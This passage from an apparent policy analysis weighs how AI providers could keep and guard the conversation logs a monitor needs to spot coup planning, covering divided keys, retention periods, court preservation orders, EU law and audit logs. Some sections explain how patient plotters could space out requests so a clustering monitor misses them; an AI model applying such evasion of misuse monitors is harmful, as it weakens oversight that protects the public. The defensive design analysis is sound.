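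Placing keyholders in different countries makes a domestic raid less effective, but it brings foreign governments into a country's politics. With two keyholders at home and three abroad, the three foreigners could open the strike coalition's records without anyone at home agreeing. To make this harder, they would need to be in separate countries, preferably ones that don't routinely cooperate on intelligence. Requiring at least one domestic keyholder to agree would stop the foreigners from acting alone, but it would also let a government that controlled both domestic keyholders block every search into its own plot.

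Choosing keyholders from opposing parties keeps the decision within the country. Suppose the governing party and the main opposition party each choose two keyholders, a judge is the fifth, and any three can open a record. Neither party can open one alone, which should prevent casual spying. In a bitter dispute, though, each pair may vote with its party, leaving the judge to decide every request. A plotter in either party would then need to win over only the judge. Requiring four of the five to agree would solve this problem, but it would let either party protect its own plotters by blocking requests.

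Every arrangement has to trade off keeping records closed against opening them when there is a real plot. Under the three-of-five rule, if a government controls two keyholders and tells them to refuse, the other three must all agree. If each approves a proper request 90% of the time, the request succeeds only 73% of the time. Keyholders in distant time zones may also need a day to respond, and a coup can be over by then.

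### What a divided key leaves exposed

Encryption protects stored records, but a monitor needs some readable form of them to compare conversations. It can detect that a new request resembles 40 older ones only if it has usable embeddings of all of them. The provider could encrypt the text and account names but leave the embeddings and safety scores readable under code numbers. Keyholders would then control who reads the coalition's memo, while the provider's engineers could still see that 40 numbered accounts belonged to the same cluster. Sealed hardware could hide the cluster from them too, within the limits of private processing.

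The five keyholders also have no power over copies they don't know about. The provider receives each conversation in readable form, so a government could order it to secretly keep a second log alongside the official one.

Dividing the decryption key among several keyholders doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the records. If a ministry stores the only encrypted copy of its own log, it can destroy the evidence without the keyholders' permission. Storing encrypted copies in several places guards against this, and adds little risk to privacy as long as the key stays safe.

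Keyholders would also need time to consider each request. The hypothetical provider would have about 2,900 files of flagged conversations a month. If three of the five keyholders each spent half an hour deciding whether reviewers could open each file, the work would take about 4,350 hours a month, or nearly six full-time staff for each of the five keyholders. Busy judges and legislators would probably start approving requests without reading them, so dividing the key works best when few requests reach the keyholders.

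### Google's decision to stop holding location history

A provider can also protect its users' data by not storing it. For years Google stored its users' Location History in one huge database, which EFF identifies as Sensorvault. Geofence warrants for this data grew to about a quarter of all warrants Google received.

In December 2023 Google announced that it would store this history on users' phones by default. It would encrypt any backups so that it couldn't read them, and delete new users' data after three months instead of 18 unless they chose otherwise. According to emptywheel's *Google Kills the Geofence Capability that Will Show ~30,000 Trump Supporters Swarmed*, Forbes confirmed that Google intended to make itself unable to answer geofence warrants. Google finished moving the data in 2025.

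Apple's experience suggests that companies receive far fewer warrants for data they don't store. Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s* reports that Google received 11,554 geofence warrants in 2020, whereas Apple, which doesn't store such data, received 13 in the first half of 2022. Google's database was also hard to replace. The ACLU of Florida expected these warrants to decline because no other known collector of location data had as many users, and a list of only a few people near a crime rarely helps the police. But investigators have kept trying other companies. A news article quoted on the forum Hacker News lists Uber, Snapchat and Yahoo among those that have received geofence requests.

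Pfefferkorn sees a lesson here for AI companies' lawyers, many of whom used to work at Google. She quotes Jackie O'Neil, then a law student at Harvard, who observed that police depend on technology companies as long as the law can't force those companies to retain or organise data. A company that never clusters its users' political conversations has no clusters to hand over. This protection doesn't depend on how judges apply the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* to chatbots.

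Users have to believe that the company has stopped. *Google's Location Data Policy Update*, from the privacy group EPIC, argues that Google broke promises it made in 2022 about location data. In January 2024, EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. An AI provider could reassure people more by letting outsiders inspect its systems than by announcing a new policy.

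### Proton's 47 refusals

Proton, a Swiss company, has done more to show that it holds no records. Its VPN service hides where users' internet traffic comes from by routing it through Proton's own servers. CyberInsider (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Proton received 47 legally binding requests for VPN users' identities, all approved by Swiss authorities, and handed over nothing. It has handed over nothing in response to any of the 458 requests it has received since 2017.

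Each request was to identify who had been connected to a particular server at a particular time. A company with connection logs could have answered this kind of reverse search, but Proton doesn't keep them. The security firm Securitum inspected Proton's Swiss infrastructure for a week in May 2026 and confirmed that the service was following its no-logs policy. The inspection is better evidence than a promise from Proton, though it can't rule out later changes.

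This protection covers only past activity, because a government can order a provider to start keeping records. In 2021, after a request from France, a Swiss order required the email service Proton to start recording the IP address of a climate activist's account. Proton complied and handed it over. A government in the middle of a power grab could go further and order every AI provider to start logging. Carrying out that order would take time, and employees might refuse or tell the public, whereas the government could use existing logs the same day.

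### The price of holding nothing

A provider that keeps no records across accounts can still run a filter on each conversation and delete the conversation afterwards. If the results of the hacking experiment also held for politics, the hypothetical provider would catch about 2.8 of the five operations without a central record, compared with 3.3 with one, a difference of one detection every two months.

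The real loss could be much larger, because a filter that checks one conversation at a time might catch hardly any operations whose separate requests all look innocent. An inventory on the user's device wouldn't help much, since each device would hold only a small part of the plan and plotters could delete the inventory.

Investigators lose evidence after the event too. On January 6, 2021, a crowd stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Donald Trump's election defeat, and the FBI used Google's location data to identify people who had been inside. Reverse searches like this can expose a lawful strike committee, but this one helped identify people who had joined an attack on the transfer of power. After Google's change, investigators of a similar attack would have to rely more on video, witnesses and seized phones.

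Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how much the central record would have contributed. With monitors as inaccurate as those in the experiment, the hypothetical provider would gain an uncertain number of detections and create a searchable record of political activity for whoever next controlled the government. For the general public, the risk outweighs the benefit. The balance would improve if monitors wrongly flagged far fewer people, or if someone found a way to keep the record from a hostile government.

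### Separate arrangements for officials and the public

Keeping no records makes much less sense for officials and AI companies' own staff. Without records, an executive could use a powerful internal system to plan a takeover and leave no trace, and a minister could do the same on a government system. The institutions they work for already have authority to supervise them, so logging their work invades their privacy less than logging a private citizen's conversations would.

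The agency or company that employs the officials and AI staff shouldn't be the only holder of their records, since its leaders may be the plotters. It could store one encrypted copy while a court and a legislature stored others, and representatives of both main parties could be among the five keyholders. Monitoring only these people would also keep the keyholders' work manageable. At the experiment's error rate, it would produce only about 29 files a month, which would take each keyholder about nine hours. Even the much higher error rate that Sun and colleagues calculated for innocent lookalikes would produce about 440 files, far fewer than the 2,900 from the public.

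A provider that insists on monitoring the public across accounts should probably hold the records itself. It has already received the conversations, so no new party would hold them, and shared keys could restrict who opens the text and the names. The provider would still have the embeddings and clusters that the monitor needs to work, and a government could demand those no matter who held the keys.

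## Setting how long the records are kept

A government can demand only the records that still exist when its order arrives, no matter who holds them. A short retention period (the time the holder keeps a record before deleting it) therefore limits the damage from a hostile demand, but it also leaves a monitor with fewer records to compare when a plot unfolds slowly.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep now

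The retention periods below apply to the consumer versions of three chatbots and come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| Record | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No fixed period; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
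| Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days | Google's general deletion schedule, except for reviewed chats | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged conversations | No fixed period | No fixed period | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores | No separate period | No separate period | Up to 7 years, if the system flagged the chat |
| Chats read by reviewers | No separate period | Up to 3 years | No separate period |

Christakis reported retention periods of two, seven and three years, mostly without naming the companies. The two- and seven-year periods are Anthropic's, and *How long do you store personal data* gives the same periods for Anthropic's business products. The three-year period is Google's. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account but keeps them even if the user deletes the originals. OpenAI reserves the right to keep deleted chats longer for security or legal reasons and sets no limit.

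A user who deletes everything promptly can therefore still leave records that last for years. Under Anthropic's policy, an automated flag is enough to start the longer retention periods. If the hypothetical provider used the same periods, its 147,000 false alarms a month would leave it holding about 3.5 million innocent conversations after two years and 12.3 million safety scores after seven. A score could outlast its conversation by up to five years, and during that time nobody could check whether it was a mistake. Every seven-year period also includes an American presidential election, so a score recorded under one administration could end up with the next. It would be safer to delete a flagged conversation and its score together, as soon as a reviewer clears the user.

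Business customers have recently won better terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-data-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this helps catch, for example, an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies in regulated industries objected and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. By September Anthropic was offering eligible customers a temporary exemption. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which covers releases up to November 2026, still lists 30 days as the default minimum.

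The exemption is only for businesses, so a protest movement with free accounts still has to accept the consumer policy.

### Thirty days of records against two years

A single order can reach 10 million political conversations if the hypothetical provider keeps them for 30 days, and 240 million if it keeps them for two years.

A longer period helps the monitor only if plots are slow. Suppose a patient operation spreads its 200 conversations evenly over 180 days instead of fitting them into one month:

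| Retention period | Political conversations on file | Share of the operation on file at once | The operation's conversations on file | The strike coalition's conversations on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 million | One-sixth | 33 | 400 |
| 90 days | 30 million | Half | 100 | 1,200 |
| 180 days | 60 million | All | 200 | 2,400 |
| Two years | 240 million | All | 200 | 9,600 |

With 30 days of records, the monitor has fewer than two conversations from each of the operation's 20 accounts. Records from 180 days cover the whole plan. Keeping them for two years quadruples the amount stored but doesn't help catch this operation, though it would help catch a slower one or let investigators look further back after a coup.

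The effect on the alarm can be larger than these shares suggest. In the earlier Brown monitor example, five requests that each scored 0.45 passed the threshold of 2. If the requests arrived ten days apart and the provider deleted each one after 30 days, the cluster would never contain more than three. The total would never exceed 1.35, and the monitor would miss the conspirators. It would also stop flagging law students who asked similar questions over a whole term.

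Plotters who know the retention period can spread out their conversations so that fewer are on file at once. Under a 30-day rule, an operation would need 20 months to hold its 200 conversations with no more than ten on file at any time. Some plotters have that long, but a faction that has just lost an election usually doesn't. In the United States, the inauguration comes about eleven weeks after a presidential election, so 30 days of records would cover around two-fifths of that period and 90 days would cover all of it.

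Those weeks are also when the opposition most needs protection. If a faction took power illegally on January 20 and seized the provider's records, it could read back to December 21 under a 30-day rule, but through the whole election campaign under a two-year rule. The older records would include what its opponents planned to do if it refused to leave.

Keeping records for 90 days instead of 30 triples the amount stored, and nobody has measured how many more power grabs a monitor would catch as a result. Until somebody does, 30 days is a sensible upper limit for the public's conversations. If investigators suspect a particular person, they can ask the provider to preserve that person's records for longer.

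Records on officials and AI companies' staff need to be kept longer, because evidence about these people is most useful after they have lost the power to suppress it. Keeping the records for five years would outlast a four-year presidential term. At 100,000 political conversations a month, the file would hold 6 million, fewer than the public has in one month. A vindictive successor could misuse this file too, so it would still need to be protected by a divided key.

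### Deleting the text and keeping a tally

A provider might delete each conversation's text, embedding and account name after 30 days, hoping to get the benefit of a long retention period without keeping a large file. For each cluster, it would keep only the centre, the number of conversations and the sum of their suspicion scores.

Suppose the patient operation's conversations are distinctive enough to form their own cluster, and the monitor raises an alarm when a cluster reaches 120 conversations. With 33 new conversations a month, the cluster passes 120 in the fourth month. Reviewers can then read the latest 33, but they know only that there were about 100 earlier ones. They can't tell whether the same 20 accounts wrote those or 100 unconnected people did. If the alarm was a mistake, much of the evidence that could clear those people is gone too.

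An ordinary operation would be even harder to find, because its lists, memos and schedules would be in separate clusters linked only by account names. Without the names, the tallies would show only that more people were asking about emergency powers, which would also happen before any disputed election.

The provider could restore the connections by keeping a code number for each account, but it would then have a long-lived record of who had worked on what. A ministry looking for the strike committee might want that record more than the text of the conversations. Even tallies with no code numbers carry some risk, because a cluster's centre describes its topic, and a government could order the provider to report every account whose next conversation falls close to that centre.

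Some companies have found another way to avoid keeping the text themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a business customer's related conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consulting firm, explains how it works:

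1. A safety classifier refers a conversation to the system, or the system selects it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and saves them in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is stored.
4. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of misuse and how serious it is, but receives none of the text.

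Unlike a tally, this system keeps the original conversations, so someone can check an alarm against them. A union with such an arrangement would also have its own records, as the NAACP did, and could contest a demand for them. But only eligible businesses can use the system, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) confirms that it excludes consumer ChatGPT plans.

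It could also fail when the customer is the plotter. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. That suits a bank worried about stolen passwords, but if a ministry were planning to stay in power illegally, the warning would go to the ministry itself. OpenAI's version handles this somewhat better, because OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each flag and can act on them.

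### How a copyright suit overrode OpenAI's deletion policy

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's conversations as evidence that it reproduced their work. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, from then on, all output it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

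The order covered people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says it affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and customers who connected their own software without a zero-retention agreement. The software developer Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order covered even temporary chats. OpenAI protested that keeping everything indefinitely broke its privacy commitments. It appealed the order but complied in the meantime.

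The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. It also exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans.

The duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reports that it also had to preserve data from accounts the Times had flagged. Under the agreement, OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. That exemption seems to have come only at the end, since OpenAI's original list of unaffected customers didn't include Europeans.

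In October 2025 OpenAI described the remaining data as dating from April to September, although the order wasn't issued until the middle of May. The likely explanation is OpenAI's 30-day deletion process. If a user deleted a chat on April 20, OpenAI might not have erased it before the order arrived. The chat would have disappeared from the user's screen, so the user had every reason to think it was gone.

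A second dispute was about how many conversations the newspapers could examine. In July 2025 they asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, and they accepted. In October OpenAI proposed instead to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the newspapers' work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025), OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations.

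Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the reasons. Chats that didn't copy any articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Users were protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the newspapers could do with the rest. Judge Stein also found no rule that required the least intrusive method. He was applying a lenient test, under which he would overturn Judge Wang's rulings only if they were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports.

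Judge Stein gave weight to the fact that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. Less than six months later, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about location records in *Chatrie*. But that case was about government searches, so it doesn't directly protect users in a civil suit.

The sample posed much less of a threat to political groups than the preservation order. If OpenAI held 20 billion chats, each had a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so a group with 400 conversations would have about a one in three chance that at least one was included. But removing names would help an individual more than an organisation, because a list of workplaces and a strike date could identify the coalition without any names.

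In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If these don't overlap with the earlier 20 million, the total is 108 million, close to the 120 million the newspapers originally wanted.

In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, and that deletions continued after the preservation order. They also alleged that OpenAI could already search its logs in 2025, when it told the court that it would have to design a custom system to do so. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users'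 privacy, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. In early November the newspapers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The case shows that a promise to delete records protects users only once the provider has deleted them. Until then, a court can override the provider's plans and order it to keep them. The plaintiffs were newspapers in a copyright dispute and had no particular interest in any user's politics, yet the order covered nearly every consumer.

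A short period still limits the damage. Suppose a court gave the hypothetical provider the same order for the same 136 days. With a 30-day rule, the provider would start with 10 million political conversations and end with about 55 million, compared with 240 million and about 285 million under a two-year rule. Under the short rule, the coalition would also have a chance to protect itself if it heard about the order, because most of the conversations in the file would take place after the order was issued.

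The newspapers' motion points to another danger in deleting records, which is that American courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. A company that starts deleting political records once a dispute looks likely may appear to be destroying evidence, and its lawyers will probably tell it to stop. A provider therefore needs to make deletion automatic while nobody is suing it. A legislature could go further by requiring providers to delete monitoring records on time and barring courts from suspending that duty for everyone at once.

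### What European governments can order companies to keep

European data-protection law is the most likely reason the agreement released European conversations. The European Union has also had a long legal fight over whether governments can make companies keep records about everyone.

To help investigate serious crime, the EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The Court accepted the aim but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. The directive also didn't adequately limit officials' access to the records, didn't require a court or independent body to approve that access beforehand, and applied its time limits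 regardless of how useful each kind of data was. The Court added that such retention could make people feel constantly watched.

Governments then defended their own national laws, and the Court gradually set out what they could still do:

- In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that national laws can't require general retention to fight crime either. They can require companies to keep data about particular groups or places that have a link to serious crime.
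- In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to check that the threat exists.
- In a second *La Quadrature du Net* case (2024), it allowed general retention of IP addresses even for ordinary offences, provided that companies store them so separately from other data that nobody can reconstruct a person's private life.

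A permanent law that made AI providers keep everyone's political conversations in case some were part of a plot would almost certainly fail these tests. The 2020 ruling also rejected general retention duties for companies that host online content. A chatbot provider might argue about whether it belongs in that category, but the Court's reasoning would apply even more strongly to chatbot logs, because they consist mainly of what people wrote, and the annulled directive didn't cover the content of communications.

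The national-security exception fits power grabs well, because the Court described national security as including protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional or political structures, as a coup could. A government with good evidence of a coup could probably order companies to keep non-content data for a few months. It would have a much weaker case for ordering them to keep everyone's conversations, since the exception concerns data about communications, not their contents.

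But the government decides when to declare the threat. A head of state planning to stay in power illegally could call the strike coalition the plotters and order retention to find them. The Court's safeguard is independent review, which works only while judges are free to reject the claim. A government that has already subdued its courts could therefore use this exception more easily than an honest government could.

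### Political opinions under the GDPR

A different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to a provider that keeps logs on its own initiative. It bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it for the purpose for which they process it. Article 9 also prohibits them from processing data that reveals political opinions or trade-union membership unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

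The Court of Justice reads this prohibition broadly. In a 2022 case, it held that data can be protected even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that neither the accuracy of the information nor the company's purpose matters. A cluster labelled "general strike" would probably be protected data if it contained account numbers, even if half the people in it opposed the strike. A safety score that was high because of someone's political work might also be protected.

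Google justifies its detection of abuse in Europe partly by its own, its users' and the public's "legitimate interests". That is a recognised basis for handling ordinary personal data, but it isn't among the exceptions in Article 9. A provider looking for political plots would have to choose from these:

- **Explicit consent.** Users would have to agree freely and could withdraw, so plotters would simply say no.
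- **Data the person has clearly made public.** This could cover a published leaflet but not a private draft.
- **Substantial public interest.** Preventing a coup would qualify, but the provider would need a European or national law that authorises the monitoring, is proportionate and protects the people affected.

The last of these is the only realistic choice, so a European monitor for power grabs would probably need its own statute. With error rates like those in the hacking experiment, that statute would be hard to make proportionate. At best, about one flag in 224 would be correct, and a legislature would have to justify having the provider keep the other 223 people's political work for two years.

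Providers could reasonably reply that every chatbot already stores political conversations and that European regulators haven't shut them down. The law on ordinary chat histories is also less settled than Article 9's wording suggests. But someone who saves a chat has asked the provider to store it. Sorting chats by political subject and comparing their authors is a new use that the user didn't ask for, and it makes political opinion the basis of the file.

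The provider could more easily justify monitoring that doesn't depend on users' opinions. To find forged documents or networks of fake identities, it could compare payment cards, login times and copied text, and delete the political content of innocent chats within days. But European law would give the strike coalition little help if its members lived in Chicago, because the GDPR mainly protects people in Europe and anyone whose data a company processes through its European offices.

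## Setting who may open a record and checking that the rule is kept

Even a record kept for only 30 days can do harm if the wrong person opens it. The provider therefore needs rules about who may see which records, and outsiders need a way to find out when someone breaks those rules.

### Five stages from a flag to a referral

Staff can learn about a suspicious group gradually, so that they rule out most innocent people before anyone reads those people's words or learns their names. A provider could use the scheme below for officials' records, and for the public's records if it insists on monitoring the public.

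| Stage | Who decides | Evidence needed | What goes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | The monitor, using a threshold that managers set in writing | A high suspicion score, or enough suspicious entries in one cluster | The scores, the threshold and the software version |
| Summary without names | One reviewer | The flag | The summary, and the reason for closing the file or continuing |
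| Selected text | Two reviewers from different teams | A sign of violence, deception or another listed kind of misuse; a political topic isn't enough | Which conversations they opened, and why those |
| Identity | Someone outside the company | Text that points to listed misuse, and a reason why the provider needs a name | The evidence on both sides, the decision, and when the user will hear of it |
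| Action or referral | A senior manager and the outside approver | Evidence against this person, not just the group | The action, who received any referral, and how the user can appeal |

The provider can often skip the identity stage, because it can refuse a request or close an account using only a code number. It needs a name mainly to make a referral.

Suppose the hypothetical provider's monitor produces 2,900 files a month, nearly all of them innocent. If the first reviewer, the pair of reviewers and the outside approver each wrongly pass on 10% of the innocent files they receive, about 290 will reach the pair, 29 will reach the outside approver and three will be wrongly approved. But this assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, and a file that puzzles one careful reader, as the strike coalition's would, is likely to puzzle the next one too.

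### Who approves and who hears about it

Two-person approval mainly protects users from a rogue employee. If one reviewer in 100 would misuse a search, only about one randomly chosen pair in 10,000 would consist of two such reviewers. The second approval helps only if that reviewer reads the file. Managers can check this by slipping in some requests that nobody should approve and counting how many are approved.

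An executive could order both employees to cooperate, so an outsider should make the decision about identity. A retired judge could do this, or the keyholders could if the provider divides the decryption key. At four hours each, 29 requests a month would take about 116 hours, which is less than one full-time job.

Staff can't wait for an outside approver if a file contains a plan to shoot legislators tomorrow. OpenAI already requires agencies that request data in an emergency to explain the emergency, why there is no time for normal legal process, and how the data would avert the harm. A provider's own staff could disclose a name after answering the same questions in writing, and the outside approver could review the decision within a day.

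EFF wants AI companies to promise in advance that they will notify users of demands for their data, so that users can challenge the demands themselves. OpenAI's policy makes exceptions for emergencies in which notice could be dangerous and for cases where notice would defeat its purpose, such as when an account has been hijacked. If a gag order prevents notice, OpenAI tells the user once the order expires.

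That policy covers government demands but not the company's own reviews. A rule for those reviews could require the provider to tell users within 30 days that someone has learned their identity. The outside approver could postpone the notice for 90 days at a time, for a written reason such as danger to a witness, but couldn't cancel it. Notifying everyone whose conversation the monitor flags would be harder to justify, since about 147,000 notices a month would frighten many people who had nothing to fear. The provider could publish totals for flagged conversations instead.

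### Banning searches by party or cause

Reviewers should start from a flag or a valid legal order, never from the name of a party, union, candidate or cause. But a reviewer could get around a list of forbidden words by pasting in a strike leaflet and asking for similar conversations, or by uploading a list of donors' email addresses that doesn't mention a party.

The ban therefore has to cover similarity searches and lists of people, and the software should limit how many accounts one search can return. With a limit of 50, someone looking for 19,000 donors would need at least 380 searches, which other people would probably notice.

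A party's leaders may be plotting a coup, and this rule would stop reviewers from searching for its members. Reviewers could still investigate a flagged forgery and follow the evidence from one account to the next, even if it led to party headquarters. This would take longer than searching by membership, but it would require evidence about each person investigated.

### How the FBI searched for donors and protesters

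Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) describes how this also exposed Americans' messages. An agency gave an American company a foreigner's identifier, such as an email address, and the company handed over the messages sent to and from it. If the foreigner had written to someone in Chicago, the agency got that person's replies too. FBI agents could then search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant.

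Written rules limited these searches, but agents repeatedly broke them. In June 2020, around the time of the demonstrations over George Floyd's murder, the FBI searched for 133 people arrested in connection with civil unrest and protests. An FBI employee also searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The candidate ran against an incumbent and lost, according to the news site The Record.

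The public learned about these searches from a ruling that the secret foreign-intelligence court issued on April 21, 2022. The government released a redacted version on May 19, 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023). The release came almost three years after the protest searches, too late to help anyone organising in the summer of 2020.

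The reported number of searches for Americans has fallen enormously since then:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What affected the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Searches included Section 702 data unless the agent opted out |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Agents had to opt in; the figure counts each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The FBI tightened its internal procedures |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law took effect, but the count left out one search tool |
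| 2025 | 7,413 | The count reportedly left out a similar tool |

The figures from 2022 onwards come from an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. Goitein puts the 2022 total at 204,090 if repeated searches count separately. Even so, a change in the default setting seems to have prevented millions of searches. An AI provider could set a similar default, leaving political records out of every staff search unless the staff member asks for them and gives a reason.

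In April 2024 Congress required FBI agents to record their reasons for each search of this kind and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. It also told the Justice Department to audit the searches. But the FBI had a filtering tool that listed everyone who had been in contact with a target, and agents could pick a name and read that person's messages. The FBI didn't regard this as a search, so it didn't count these lookups or apply the new rules to them. Justice Department officials discovered the tool in August 2024, and the department reported that it had shut the tool down in early 2025.

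The problem apparently continued. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) cites newspaper reports of a classified March 2026 opinion in which a court found that the FBI was using another such tool without following the law's requirements. The NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, and outsiders can't check the opinion while it remains classified.

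Goitein, who works there, acknowledges that court opinions and a report by the Justice Department's inspector general suggest that the FBI has broken the rules less often since the 2024 law. But nobody audited the lookups made with the filtering tool, so the rate of violations among them is unknown. Requiring a judge's approval also achieves little if agents can open the file without it. Goitein points out that from 2018 to 2024 the FBI needed a warrant to read Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations, and never complied.

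Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they run out. The latest order apparently dates from March, and the Brennan Center estimates that it will end on March 17, 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Unless Congress renews the law, the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target.

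The government wants Section 702 renewed and says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Supporters in both parties hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that they want to act before the arrival of a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme. On November 12, EFF and more than 25 other groups objected to using the defence bill and asked for a court order to be required before any search for Americans' messages. Both the use of the defence bill and the court-order requirement were still unsettled in the latest reports, from mid-November.

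### A log that shows missing entries

An AI provider could easily repeat the FBI's mistake. Its engineers might log every search that reviewers type but not their clicks on a button labelled "show other accounts in this cluster", even though one click could reveal every member of a strike committee. To prevent this, the database itself should write a log entry before it releases any record, whichever tool is used.

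The provider can also make the log tamper-evident, so that nobody can change it unnoticed. This relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different code. The system computes the code for each log entry as

*code of entry n* = *H*(*text of entry n*, *code of entry n − 1*)

where *H* is the hash function. Every code therefore depends on all the earlier entries. If a manager deletes entry 57, the codes from entry 58 onwards no longer match. The manager could recalculate them all, but not if the provider sends the latest code each night to outsiders, such as a university and a court. Their copy would expose the change.

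Even a tamper-evident log can't show a search that was never logged. An auditor can look for such searches by comparing the number of records that left the database, counted independently, with the number the log accounts for. If 12,000 records left in a week and the log accounts for 9,000, somebody has opened 3,000 without permission or found a way around the system. The comparison works even if the auditor doesn't know that the tool they used exists.

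The log itself needs protection, because it shows whom the provider suspected. It should identify users by code number and reviewers by their real names.

### Testing for partisan bias

Even if every search is in the log, the monitor may flag one side more often than the other. An auditor can test for this with matched requests:

1. Write 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in whom they help. In one pair, both users might ask for a list of workplaces sorted by support for Saturday's rally, but one rally is for the government and the other against it.
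2. Have people from both camps discard pairs that they consider unfair, before anyone knows the results.
3. Submit the requests from test accounts that are alike in age, location and payment method.
4. Use a copy of the monitor and restore it to the same starting point before each request. Otherwise the auditor's own requests could accumulate in a cluster and set off the alarm.
5. Compare the flag rates and publish them, whatever they are.

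Suppose the monitor flags 15 of the supporters' requests (1.5%) and 30 of the opponents' (3%). If the side made no difference, each of the 45 flags would be equally likely to come from either side, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15, in either direction, would be about 3.6%.

The gap could be due to chance, but this isn't very likely. Researchers commonly treat a probability below 5% as evidence of a real difference. Still, an auditor who tested 28 unbiased monitors should expect about one of them to show a gap this large. The size of the bias is also uncertain, since the data fit a true gap from about 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

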